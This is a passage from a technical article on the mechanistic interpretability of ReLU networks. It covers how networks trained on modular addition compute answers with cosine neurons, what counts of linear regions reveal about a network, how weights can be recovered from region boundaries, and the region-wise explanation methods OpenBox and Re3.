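The right answer, 1, has the highest score, but that score is 6.3% too low because eight phases are too few to separate the second harmonic from the sixth, tenth, fourteenth and so on. These higher harmonics are small (the sixth is 3/35 of the second), but they no longer average to zero. The error is largest when they all line up, as they do for 10 + 2 and the answer 12, where the score is 0.125 instead of 0.1061, or 17.8% too high. With 16 evenly spaced phases the worst error is 4.0%, and it keeps falling roughly as the inverse square of the number of neurons.

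An error of 17.8% in the score has little effect on the answer here. As a function of c, the eight-neuron score is still a cosine, and its peak is never more than 2.6° from the correct hour, while the hours are 30° apart. So the eight neurons give the right answer for 132 of the 144 pairs of hours. The other 12 are pairs of opposite hours, such as 3 and 9, for which every neuron outputs zero.

### The trained networks and the error bound

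The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely is a one-layer transformer with constant attention, 512 ReLU neurons and p = 59. They trained it on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs, and it answers all of them correctly. It uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the preactivation and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase.

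The phases cover the circle closely. For frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians (about 3°) apart on average, which implies roughly 116 neurons. But the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049, so they are about as irregular as gaps between random points. Random phases with equal weights would typically give an error of 20% or more in the integral, and evenly spaced ones less than 0.1%. The measured error is 5%, so the irregular gaps must cancel out over longer stretches, or the weights must partly compensate for them.

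Yip and colleagues also derived a bound on the error that doesn't require running the network. The integrand changes by at most 2 per radian, so at any point in a neuron's rectangle, the rectangle's height is off by at most twice that point's distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these errors over all the neurons gives one bound that holds for every a, b and c. A further term allows for output phases that aren't exactly doubled.

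| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Bound from the weights | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral, so any bound below 100% is informative. The bounds are about ten times too large because they assume that errors never cancel. Errors from a crowded stretch of the circle partly offset those from a sparse stretch next to it, but Yip and colleagues found no quick way to calculate by how much.

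Checking the bound takes much less computation than running the network. They estimate that evaluating the layer on every input takes on the order of inputs × neurons × input dimensions operations, here 3,481 × 512 × 128, or about 228 million. They aimed for a number of operations proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, about 69,000. The integration bound needs only on the order of 512 + 59 steps. They treat this reduction as a measure of how well they understand the layer.

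The bound doesn't prove that the network adds correctly. It covers only the |x| half of ReLU at the four main frequencies, leaving out the linear half, the biases and the connections that bypass the layer. Even if it covered those too, errors as large as the bounds allow could make a wrong answer score higher than the right one.

The pattern is common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched (ignoring neurons dominated by a constant), and in 78 of those 100, the phase doubling was clear at every frequency. Of the 358 frequencies in these 100 networks, 82% had all measured errors below 10%. Phases counted as evenly spread if the average gap exceeded the standard deviation. Only 54 of the 100 networks passed this test, and randomly scattered phases would often pass it too.

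### Secondary frequencies

The integral predicts pizza scores, but the network's actual scores fit the clock formula better, with an R² of 0.98 versus 0.86 for the pizza formula. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the |x| half of ReLU, the pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 versus 0.85 for the clock formula. So something in the linear half must be correcting the pizza scores.

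They traced it to each neuron's second-largest frequency, which is almost always twice the main one. Its phase is about 2φᵢ + π. On its own, the integral for this secondary frequency comes to

−(π/2) · cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

multiplied by the small weight of the secondary frequency. When a and b are opposite each other, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the expression favours the right answer just where the pizza score vanishes.

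Adding a small secondary component with weight β to each neuron also repairs the eight-neuron clock. For 9 + 3, the neurons with phases 0° and 180° now output β and the others stay at zero, so the score is proportional to cos(30° · c), which is highest at 12. The answers for the other 11 opposite pairs are also correct, and the remaining 132 answers don't change if β is small enough.

Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that their network's circles came in pairs, with one circle having twice the frequency of the other, and suggested that the extra circles compensate for the weak spot. But the extra circles contributed little to that network's final predictions. The correction may also depend on network size, since McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that secondary frequencies fade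 as layers get wider.

### Which parts have to be curved

If the account is right, the network should work with any activation function that produces a second harmonic. To test this, He and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons and p = 23 using ReLU, then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and the exponential function, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x and x³. The derivation predicts the failure with x³ because the cube of a cosine contains only the first and third harmonics. This experiment is probably the most direct evidence that the network relies on the second harmonic.

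The input weights don't have to be cosines either. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons to add modulo 97, using separate input weights for a and b. The input weights became near-perfect square waves, with one positive and one negative value. The phase of the output weights was the sum of the two input phases, which is twice the input phase when both inputs share one.

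With these weights idealised to +1 and −1, the neuron outputs 2 when both of its input weights are positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has hardly any curve. But with cosine output weights, averaging over random phases gives an exact cosine, (2/π²) cos(k(a + b − c)). In networks that Swaroop built with ideal weights, 128 neurons gave an accuracy of 79.7% with square-wave input weights and 74.8% with cosine input weights. With 512 neurons, both came close to 100%.

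Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong. Replacing each neuron's weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and phase raised accuracy on new pairs from 0.4% to 95.8%. Swaroop concludes that the right algorithm is already largely present in the weights of a network that has only memorised its training data. That seems fair, but the idealised network poorly describes the behaviour of the original, which gets nearly every new pair wrong. A formula fitted to the weights therefore needs checking against the network's outputs.

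### Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms

Zhong and colleagues described the clock and the pizza as two algorithms that similar networks can learn. They measured the ratio of the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b to its variation across all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention, as expected if only the first network's scores depend strongly on a − b.

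Later work has weakened the distinction. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first hidden layer, nearly every neuron's preactivation was one cosine in *a* plus one cosine in *b*, with no product of the two. Replacing the neurons with these fitted formulas rarely reduced accuracy. Nanda and colleagues had used more complicated formulas that included products, but McCracken's team needed product terms only in the deeper layers of transformers.

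Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, then worked out which shapes the preactivations of such simple neurons can form. If each neuron has the same phase for a and b, the preactivations depend only on the sum of the two circle points, so they fill a disc, as in the pizza. If the two phases are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case allows that layer to form the clock, in which every pair with the same sum lands on the same point of a circle. Across hundreds of trained networks, ordinary and constant attention both gave nearly equal phases and the same disc. The network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock also had the disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance in a group of neurons that share one frequency.

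This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin the same way. Their scores still differ, but secondary frequencies show how a network can start with a pizza and still produce clock-like scores. So the two are probably better understood as variations on one method than as separate algorithms.

The torus appears when a network has separate weights for a and b, as Swaroop's did. Wang and colleagues prove that for independent random phases the average is (4/3π²) cos(k(a + b − c)). The average no longer has a factor that depends on a − b, so the problem with opposite numbers disappears. Their guarantee is very weak, however. For p = 59 it applies only to networks with at least roughly 590 million neurons, whereas the networks Swaroop constructed with the same cosine weights reached 99.99% accuracy modulo 97 with 512 neurons.

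McCracken and colleagues propose one abstract algorithm for all these networks, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10 modulo 91. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one. By their formula, for p = 59, five random frequencies have a 90% probability of giving the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus 100 times larger, nine are enough. This fits the three to five main frequencies in most of Yip's networks. But the algorithm is abstract enough to include both the clock and the pizza, and McCracken and colleagues leave open how many neurons each frequency needs. The integral is more useful for that question because it relates the error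 to the number and spacing of the phases.

### Networks without this symmetry

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime. Earlier work had found that such networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. A pattern appears after writing each non-zero number as a power of a fixed base and relabelling it by its exponent. Modulo 7, for instance, every non-zero number is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵ = 5. The network multiplies by adding exponents around a circle, like hours on a clock, a symmetry that is hidden when the numbers are in their original order.

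A larger model may use cosines without adding in the task's modulus. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds hours in base 10, as it does months, instead of on a circle with a period of 24.

The general mechanism should carry over to an ordinary classifier, since it doesn't require a cyclic task. If the input weights of ReLU neurons point in many directions in a plane and their output weights vary smoothly with direction, the neurons' sum approximates a smooth function, and gaps between the directions limit the accuracy. BlueDot's detectors are an uneven example, with output weights that all have the same sign. Two of the methods could also be tried on such a network: swapping the activation function after training, and bounding the error using the slope of the integrand and the gaps between neurons.

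The exact formulas would not carry over to countries and foods, which lack the symmetry of modular addition. There, every shift of the inputs gives an equally good version of the task, so no phase is better than another and training tends to spread the neurons around the circle. The same symmetry makes the weights periodic and gives the integral a closed form. For countries and foods, a researcher would first have to find the relevant plane and then measure how the output weights depend on direction, and the resulting integral might have no simple formula. There would also be no complete list of inputs to test the result on.

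Yip and colleagues expect some of their steps to work without a closed form, especially separating the directions that affect the output from those that don't, and ordering the neurons by a single variable. They also warn that the analysis took a lot of mathematical work by hand and would need automated tools to be practical elsewhere.

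## What the number of linear regions says about a trained network

The cosine analysis depended on a formula for what the network computes, and most networks have no such formula. Researchers can still count a network's linear regions, and they have long used the count to measure how complicated a function the network can compute. For example, the 16 main detectors of BlueDot's country feature can cut their plane into at most 137 regions, although 16 neurons have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 conceivable on/off patterns. The plane starts as one region, each of the 16 lines adds one, and each of the 120 crossings between two lines adds another. In d dimensions, m hyperplanes give at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) regions, and they reach this maximum when they are in general position, which in a plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point.

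### What depth makes possible

This formula covers a single hidden layer. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) proved in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that the largest possible count grows exponentially with depth. Their construction folds the input space as the sawtooth network does, but along every axis at once.

With two inputs and eight neurons in the first layer, four neurons can fold the x-axis into four equal strips, and the other four can do the same to the y-axis. The first layer then maps 16 squares of the input plane onto the same square. Eight neurons in a second layer can cut that square into 37 pieces, and every cut appears in all 16 copies, so the network has at least 16 × 37 = 592 regions. Four layers of four neurons can produce 704 regions, while a single layer of 16 neurons can produce at most 137.

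Montúfar and colleagues presented the number of linear regions as a measure of flexibility. In their example, a network with two layers of 10 neurons followed a decision boundary more closely than one with a single layer of 20. They also pointed out that a small change to the weights never destroys regions, because each region has some volume. Random weights therefore have a non-zero, though possibly tiny, chance of producing a very large count.

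### What random and trained networks have

Five years later, Hanin and Rolnick studied how many regions a typical network has. They proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that, for random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Their next paper, on activation patterns, extended this to d dimensions. For N ≥ d neurons, the average number of activation regions per unit volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!. The constant T depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases, and the formula doesn't contain the depth.

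Along a line through the input space, a neuron adds a boundary each time its preactivation crosses zero. To add many boundaries, the preactivation has to swing up and down repeatedly, and the bias has to put zero within the range of the swings. This takes either very large swings or a carefully chosen bias. Random weights rarely produce either, and Hanin and Rolnick suspect that they are also hard to find with gradient-based training.

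Hanin and Rolnick's experiments are consistent with this. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, dipped slightly early in training and then recovered. For three layers of 32 neurons, N²/2 is 4,608, while the number of conceivable patterns is about 8 × 10²⁸. They also tried to increase the count by making networks memorise random labels. The count rose with the amount to memorise, but only by a small constant factor.

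These low counts are for two-dimensional slices. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the theorem gives only the trivial bound of 2ᴺ regions per unit of volume.

Gaines and Bi counted every region in the whole input space of small trained networks. Starting from one region, their algorithm uses linear programming to find which boundaries are faces of the region, crosses each of them and repeats. The networks learned to separate three clusters of random points. With four inputs, the averages and standard deviations were as follows (the figure for one layer of 32 comes from the formula):

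| Hidden neurons | One layer | Two equal layers | Four equal layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,517 | 2,245 ± 630 | 448 ± 119 |
| 32 | 41,449 | 42,243 ± 8,608 | 35,767 ± 9,494 |

With 32 neurons, depth makes little difference to the number of regions, as Hanin and Rolnick would predict. The folding construction would give two layers of 16 neurons at least 644,352 regions, about 15 times as many as the trained networks had. With 16 neurons, the deepest networks have by far the fewest regions, probably because a layer of four neurons passes on fewer than four dimensions whenever one of its neurons is off.

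Gaines and Bi also proved two results about how regions fit together. The first is that in d dimensions, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. The plane with thirteen regions from the example with neuron E has 19 edges between regions, so its average is 38/13, or about 2.9, below the limit of 4. The average rises towards the limit as neurons are added. In four dimensions, it was already 7.85 out of 8 for a network with four layers of 16 neurons, so it indicates very little about what a network has learned. The second result limits how many boundaries a path must cross between any two regions. For four layers of 16, the limit is 17⁴ = 83,521, but the estimated number was only about 76.

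Counting linear regions exactly isn't feasible for large networks. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of counting problems believed to be intractable. The simple formula for one layer assumes general position, and the hard cases are arrangements that violate this assumption. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one linear region. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* counted the regions of MNIST networks exactly, but only for networks with 22 hidden neurons. For much larger networks, researchers count along lines, on slices or near data points.

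### Where the boundaries go during training

*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) limited the number of regions near each data point by counting the neurons that could change state within a small ball around it. If C neurons could change state, the ball contains at most 2ᶜ regions. During training, this upper limit tended to fall for the first several epochs (passes through the training data) and then rise.

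Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained networks for much longer in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* and found a second fall. They surrounded each data point with a small frame of points, passed the frame through the network, and counted the neurons in each layer that were on for some of these points and off for others. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second fall began after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs. Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST runs lasted 20 epochs, so they would have ended before it began.

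During this fall, the boundaries move away from the training points and gather around the decision boundary, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration. At about the same time, the network becomes more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause a mistake. They connect this to grokking, the sudden improvement on new data that some networks show long after fitting the training data. They saw similar changes in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. The word "always" in the title is too strong, because they found no grokking in their own experiments with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations during training.

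The neighbour counts that Gaines and Bi report may reflect the same process. In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house prices, regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours. In the two classifiers, these regions were also more likely than others to extend to infinity. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier concentrates its complexity between the classes, which leaves much of the data in the outer regions. They can't fully explain the extra neighbours, and for two of the three datasets they could enumerate only part of the partition.

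Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, tried to explain the late fall mathematically. They add a little random noise to every bias, which makes each boundary jitter, and define the density at a point x as the average area of boundary per unit of volume around it. Approximately,

density at x = Σ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(x),

averaged over the noise, where ∇zᵢ is the slope of neuron i's preactivation and ρᵢ(x) is the probability density for the noise to put the neuron's boundary at x. The sum includes only neurons that affect the output at x. The slope appears because a steep preactivation passes through more possible bias values per unit of distance. Averaging the density over the data gives the network's local complexity.

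Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity is low when the hidden layers respond to input changes in only a few dimensions, or when the weights are small. This suggests that weight decay, which penalizes large weights, may lower local complexity, and networks trained with more weight decay typically had lower local complexity. They also prove that low local complexity keeps the output's average slope near the data small, as long as the later layers don't amplify changes too much. A small slope makes adversarial examples harder to find. In their MNIST experiment, local complexity and slope both fell late in training as robustness rose. The relationship was more complicated in other settings, and they leave the full training dynamics as an open problem.

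Their measure also depends on how the weights are scaled. If we double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. But noise of a fixed size then moves the boundary half as far, so the density on the boundary doubles and the band around it gets narrower.

The density of linear regions is somewhat related to curvature. Humayun and colleagues trained a small network to output sin x + cos y where x is negative and zero elsewhere, and the region boundaries were much denser on the curved half. However, regions can also be dense near a straight decision boundary. If a score is flat on both sides of a steep step, its slope has to change at the bottom and top of the step, even when the step runs along a straight line.

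### Many regions with little nonlinearity

A count of linear regions gives every boundary the same weight, however much the slope changes there. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) compares the count with a measure that accounts for the size of these changes, called the absolute deviation. This is the area between the network's output along a path between inputs and the straight line joining the output's values at the two ends.

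Gamba and colleagues then trained ResNet18 image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. The number of regions along the paths kept growing with width. Test error first rose, then fell as the networks became large enough to fit the wrong labels without much harm, and absolute deviation fell with it. So the widest networks had the most regions but were closer to linear along these paths than some narrower ones. They attribute this to neighbouring regions having nearly the same affine map.

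Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for this kind of redundancy across whole networks. Even in simple MNIST networks, fewer than 1% of images shared a region with another image. But when they replaced an image's affine map for each digit score with the nearest of that score's ten cluster centres, the accuracy of an Inception-v3 network dropped only from 99.1% to 96.6%. The accuracy of a ResNet-152 network dropped from 98.9% to 81.7%, and reached only 93.8% with 10,000 centres per score, so the amount of redundancy varies between networks. The centres don't classify images by themselves, because finding the nearest ones requires the original network to compute the image's own maps.

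In a transformer, the number of activation patterns can be a large fraction of the number of inputs. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) studied a model with about 104,000 parameters and two ReLU layers of 256 neurons each, which checks whether brackets match. In 220,738 samples, the first layer produced 67,313 different patterns, about one for every three samples, and the second produced 145,834, about two for every three. These counts are lower limits because they can't exceed the number of samples, and a larger sample would probably contain more patterns.

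McCann concludes that the layers spread the computation over many neurons, whereas a handwritten version of the algorithm used only 15. The pattern count is weak evidence for this, because it would also be high if 15 neurons did the computation and the other 241 switched on and off with little effect on the answer. McCann's finding that none of the 256 neurons in either layer had negligible weights is more relevant, although a neuron can have large weights and still have little effect on the answer.

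### The same regions with different functions

For a network with one hidden layer in general position, the number of linear regions over the whole input space depends only on the numbers of inputs and neurons, so it gives no information about the task. A network with two inputs and 16 neurons has 137 regions before and after training, whatever the dataset. In the experiments by Gaines and Bi, every network with four inputs and one layer of 16 neurons had exactly 2,517 regions.

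Knowing the exact position of every region doesn't determine what the network computes either, because the output weights don't affect where the hidden neurons switch. For example, 16 half-plane detectors that face 11.25°, 33.75° and so on around the circle, with all their boundaries passing through the centre, cut the plane into 16 wedges. The table shows what the network computes for three choices of output weight for the detector facing angle φ. Each weight is divided by 16. As before, r is the distance from the centre and θ is the direction.

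| Output weight | Function | Value at 0° | At 45° | At 90° | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about r/π | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 16 |
| cos 2φ | about r cos 2θ/(3π) | 0.104 | 0 | −0.104 | 16 |
| cos φ | exactly x/4 | 0.250 | 0.177 | 0 | 1 |

(The values are for points at distance 1.)

With equal weights, the network computes distance, and a threshold on its output gives a disc. With weights of cos 2φ, it doubles the angle, as the modular addition networks do. Its output is positive where |x| > |y| and negative where |x| < |y|, so its sign gives an XOR with two straight boundaries. The two networks have the same 16 linear regions, although only the first gives a disc.

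The output weights cos φ are a special case because opposite detectors combine into a linear function. The slope then does not change at any boundary, so all 16 activation regions merge into one linear region. A small random change to the output weights would almost certainly restore the 16 linear regions. Apart from such coincidences, changing the output weights does not change the linear regions.

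BlueDot's classifier, for example, computes all eight of its scores from the same last layer of 64 neurons, so all eight are affine on the same activation regions of layer L's space. The number of regions is therefore the same for country, which has a curved boundary in that space, as for colour, which a linear probe can read.

### The same feature with different counts

The count can also change while the feature stays the same. Going from 16 evenly spaced detectors to 32 doubles the number of wedges and makes the polygon rounder, but the network still measures distance from the centre.

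We can even raise the count without making the curve any more accurate. Replace each neuron max(0, t) by two neurons at half strength whose biases differ slightly:

½ max(0, t + ε) + ½ max(0, t − ε).

This equals max(0, t) except where t is between −ε and ε, where it is too high by at most ε/2. Each of the original 16 lines becomes a pair of parallel lines, so if the original lines were in general position, the number of regions rises from 137 to 1 + 32 + 480 = 513. Since ε can be as small as we like, two networks can have practically the same output everywhere while one has almost four times as many regions.

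Training also produces such differences. Sattelberg and colleagues trained two networks to separate a disc from a ring around it. One had a single layer of three neurons and at most seven linear regions. Three neurons is the minimum because a network whose layers have at most two neurons can't enclose a region. The other network had three layers of eight neurons and a much more intricate partition, but it solved the same problem.

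A low region count can at least rule out an accurate approximation of a curve, since a closed decision boundary has at most one side per region. With seven regions, for example, the boundary can't stay within 5% of a circle.

### Recovering weights from the boundaries

The full arrangement of boundaries contains far more information than the number of regions. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that this arrangement is often enough to recover the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and most of the weights. Two ambiguities always remain, because the network computes the same function if the neurons in a layer are reordered, or if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number.

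Their method relies on the fact that a neuron's boundary bends where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. In the earlier example with neurons A, B, C and E, suppose we have a drawing of the boundaries but don't know the weights. Three boundaries are straight lines, so their neurons are in the first layer, and the equations of the lines give each neuron's weights and bias up to a factor. E's boundary bends at A's and B's, so E is in a later layer.

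The size of a bend in E's boundary shows how much weight E gives the neuron whose boundary it crosses. At (½, 0), E's boundary turns from x = ½ to x + y = ½, so the gradient of E's preactivation changes from a multiple of (1, 0) to a multiple of (1, 1). Crossing B's boundary can only add a multiple of B's gradient, (0, 1). The two multiples must therefore be equal, so E gives B the same weight as it gives A.

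The weight from C is harder to find because E's boundary never meets C's. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it applies only when the boundaries of any two connected neurons cross. Here, E's second strand happens to determine the weight. One of its segments is x + 2y = 3/2, in the region where A and C are on. If C's weight is w, the slope there is (1, 0) + w(1, 1), which is parallel to (1, 2) only if w = −2. In other networks the weight may be impossible to determine. For example, if a neuron is off whenever a neuron in the next layer is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output.

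Rolnick and Körding also showed how to find the boundaries by querying the network. Their method searches along random lines for points where the slope changes and fits a hyperplane to the boundary around each one. If the boundary continues along the same hyperplane far away, it belongs to a first-layer neuron. The method recovered first-layer weights very accurately in networks with two to four layers, including networks trained on MNIST. Rolnick and Körding tested second-layer recovery only in two-layer networks, where the method sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights.

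The theorem about boundaries covers the weights and biases "of every hidden layer" but not the output layer, which has no ReLU and so no boundaries. The boundaries alone also don't determine the signs in the last hidden layer, although the theorem lists only order and scaling as ambiguities. A neuron's boundary is the same whichever side the neuron is active on, and the proof identifies the active side from bends in the next layer's boundaries. There are no such bends after the last hidden layer. Anyone who can query the network also has its outputs. Once they know the hidden layers, including the signs, they can fit the output weights, because the output is an affine function of the last hidden layer's activations.

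For BlueDot's classifier, the method would miss the weights that matter most. The boundaries would show the lines where the country detectors switch on or off, but not which side of its line each detector is active on, or the output weights that combine the detectors into an approximate distance from the centre. If a hidden layer reads the disc instead, the weights that combine its detectors do affect where later boundaries bend. Even then, the method would only recover weights, which someone studying their own network already has.

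## Explaining a classifier one linear region at a time

Linear regions also help explain single decisions. The coefficients of an input's affine map give the effect of each input number on the network's answer.

### Reading off the coefficients

To explain an output, we find the input's activation pattern and multiply out the affine map, which takes about one matrix multiplication per layer. In a classifier, each class score has its own row of coefficients, and we can use the difference between two rows to explain why one class scored higher than the other.

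In the network with three hidden neurons, all three are on at the input (0.8, 0.8), so the output is 2 − x − y = 0.4, with −0.8 from x, −0.8 from y and 2 from the constant. These contributions add up exactly to the output, but the coefficients are exact only inside the region, so they don't predict what happens if we set x to zero. The region's linear map gives 1.2, while the network outputs 0.8 because neuron C switches off along the way.

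### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this calculation into a method called OpenBox. It computes each training example's activation pattern and, whenever the pattern is new, stores the region's affine map and inequalities. OpenBox uses the inequalities to explain why an input belongs to the region, and the map's coefficients to explain the input's class. It adds a region without training data only if a new input falls into it.

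The tests of OpenBox used small networks. One had 22 hidden neurons and separated two classes of points in a plane. Its 20,000 training points fell into 266 regions, each with its own on/off pattern of neurons, out of about 4.2 million conceivable patterns. Two other networks, with 10 hidden neurons each, classified images of clothing. The training images fell into 78 regions for the network that separated ankle boots from bags, and 23 for the one that separated coats from pullovers.

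On 600 test images from each clothing task, OpenBox's predictions matched the network's exactly. LIME, the comparison method, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. Its predictions differed from the network's, and differed greatly for coats and pullovers. OpenBox gave about half of the images the same coefficients as their nearest neighbours.

Chu and colleagues also trained networks whose weights had to be non-negative and sparse, which made the coefficients easier to recognise as collars or shoulders. In the coat and pullover network, one region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. The region's linear classifier got 89.4% of those images right, while the best ordinary logistic regression got 84.7% of all 8,000 right. Chu and colleagues call this "divide and conquer", with the network setting aside difficult images so that a linear classifier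 can separate the rest.

The network set aside only 126 images, too few to account for its higher accuracy. Even if logistic regression got all of them wrong, leaving them out would raise logistic regression's accuracy only to 86.1%. The network therefore seems to have found a better linear classifier.

### ReLU Region Reasoning

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) present a current version, ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*. Re3 computes the map for each input separately, then averages the contributions over a dataset to rank the features. They used five tabular datasets and networks with one, two or three hidden layers. The table shows how many regions contained training examples.

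| Data | Inputs | 8 neurons | 8 + 4 neurons | 16 + 8 + 4 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone motion | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spam emails | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

In the largest spam network, the regions held fewer than two training emails each on average. The test emails fell into 507 regions, and 235 of these contained no training email. Networks that took raw MNIST pixels as input had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. Putting convolutional layers in front reduced the number of regions to between 3,227 and 6,623, but Re3's explanations then used 128 learned features instead of pixels.

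Barua and colleagues compared Re3 with LIME and SHAP, another method that estimates each feature's contribution. Re3 ranked the features identically in all 50 runs with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.09 to 0.73 for LIME and 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP, depending on the dataset. Re3 has no random step, so its consistency is not evidence that its ranking is useful. Its contributions to the class scores are exact. Its contributions to the class probabilities are approximate, although Barua and colleagues describe them as exact, because the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities is curved and Re3 uses only its slope at the input.

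Related methods present the same maps differently. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds linear models from selected paths through the network. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues convert the whole network into an exactly equivalent decision tree. Each test in the tree can involve many inputs, so they summarise the tree with feature importances. They report that the conversion can still be too computationally demanding for image tasks.

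### "Why" and "why not"

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses the region's inequalities as well as its coefficients. Its "why" explanation starts with the inequalities that define the input's region and adds the conditions under which the chosen class has the highest score. The method then uses linear programs to remove every inequality that the others imply. The remaining inequalities describe a set of inputs that the network assigns to the same class using the same linear function.

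A "why not" explanation covers why the network did not assign the input to another class. The algorithm first checks whether that class has the highest score anywhere in the input's own region. If it does, the explanation is the difference between the two classes' scores. Otherwise, the algorithm tries every activation pattern that differs in one neuron, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the other class can have the highest score. The explanation is then the set of inequalities that separate the two regions. Of the regions where the other class can score highest, this one switches the fewest neurons, though another may need a smaller change to the input.

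Woods and colleagues expect the search to stop quickly in practice, but they report no experiments. Most of the patterns it tries don't correspond to real regions. Gaines and Bi showed that a region in a network with d inputs has at most 2d neighbours on average. With four inputs and 1,000 neurons, then, at most about eight of the 1,000 single switches reach a real region on average. If the search has to try three switches at once, it must test about 166 million patterns. Moving only between real neighbours would avoid much of this work.

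Listing every region in advance is harder still. According to Woods and colleagues, the best known method takes time proportional to the number of regions. They mention a parallel algorithm that can handle networks with thousands of neurons, yet they also call full enumeration generally infeasible even for small networks. Both can be true because the number of inputs matters so much. For one hidden layer in general position, the formula for hyperplane arrangements gives:

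| Inputs | Neurons | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 500,501 |
| 10 | 100 | about 19 trillion |
| 784 | 30 | about 1.07 billion |

*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) enumerated over a hundred million regions in networks trained on part of EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. A single layer of 27 neurons would reach that number if the input had at least 27 dimensions. Full enumeration therefore becomes impractical for image networks at a few dozen neurons, though it can work for thousands of neurons when the input has only two dimensions. OpenBox and Re3 avoid the problem by visiting only regions that contain data.

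### The coefficients of a disc reader

Consider again the 16 evenly spaced half-plane detectors whose average S approximates distance from the centre. Let the network answer "inside" when S is below 0.320. Its boundary is then a 16-sided polygon whose sides are at distance 1 from the centre. Each wedge has its own affine map, with a constant of zero and these coefficients:

| Middle of the wedge | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of y |
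|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.320 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.296 | 0.123 |
| 45° | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| 67.5° | 0.123 | 0.296 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.320 |

The other 11 wedges continue the pattern. Every coefficient vector points outwards along the middle of its wedge and has length 0.320. Opposite wedges have opposite vectors, so the 16 vectors sum to zero.

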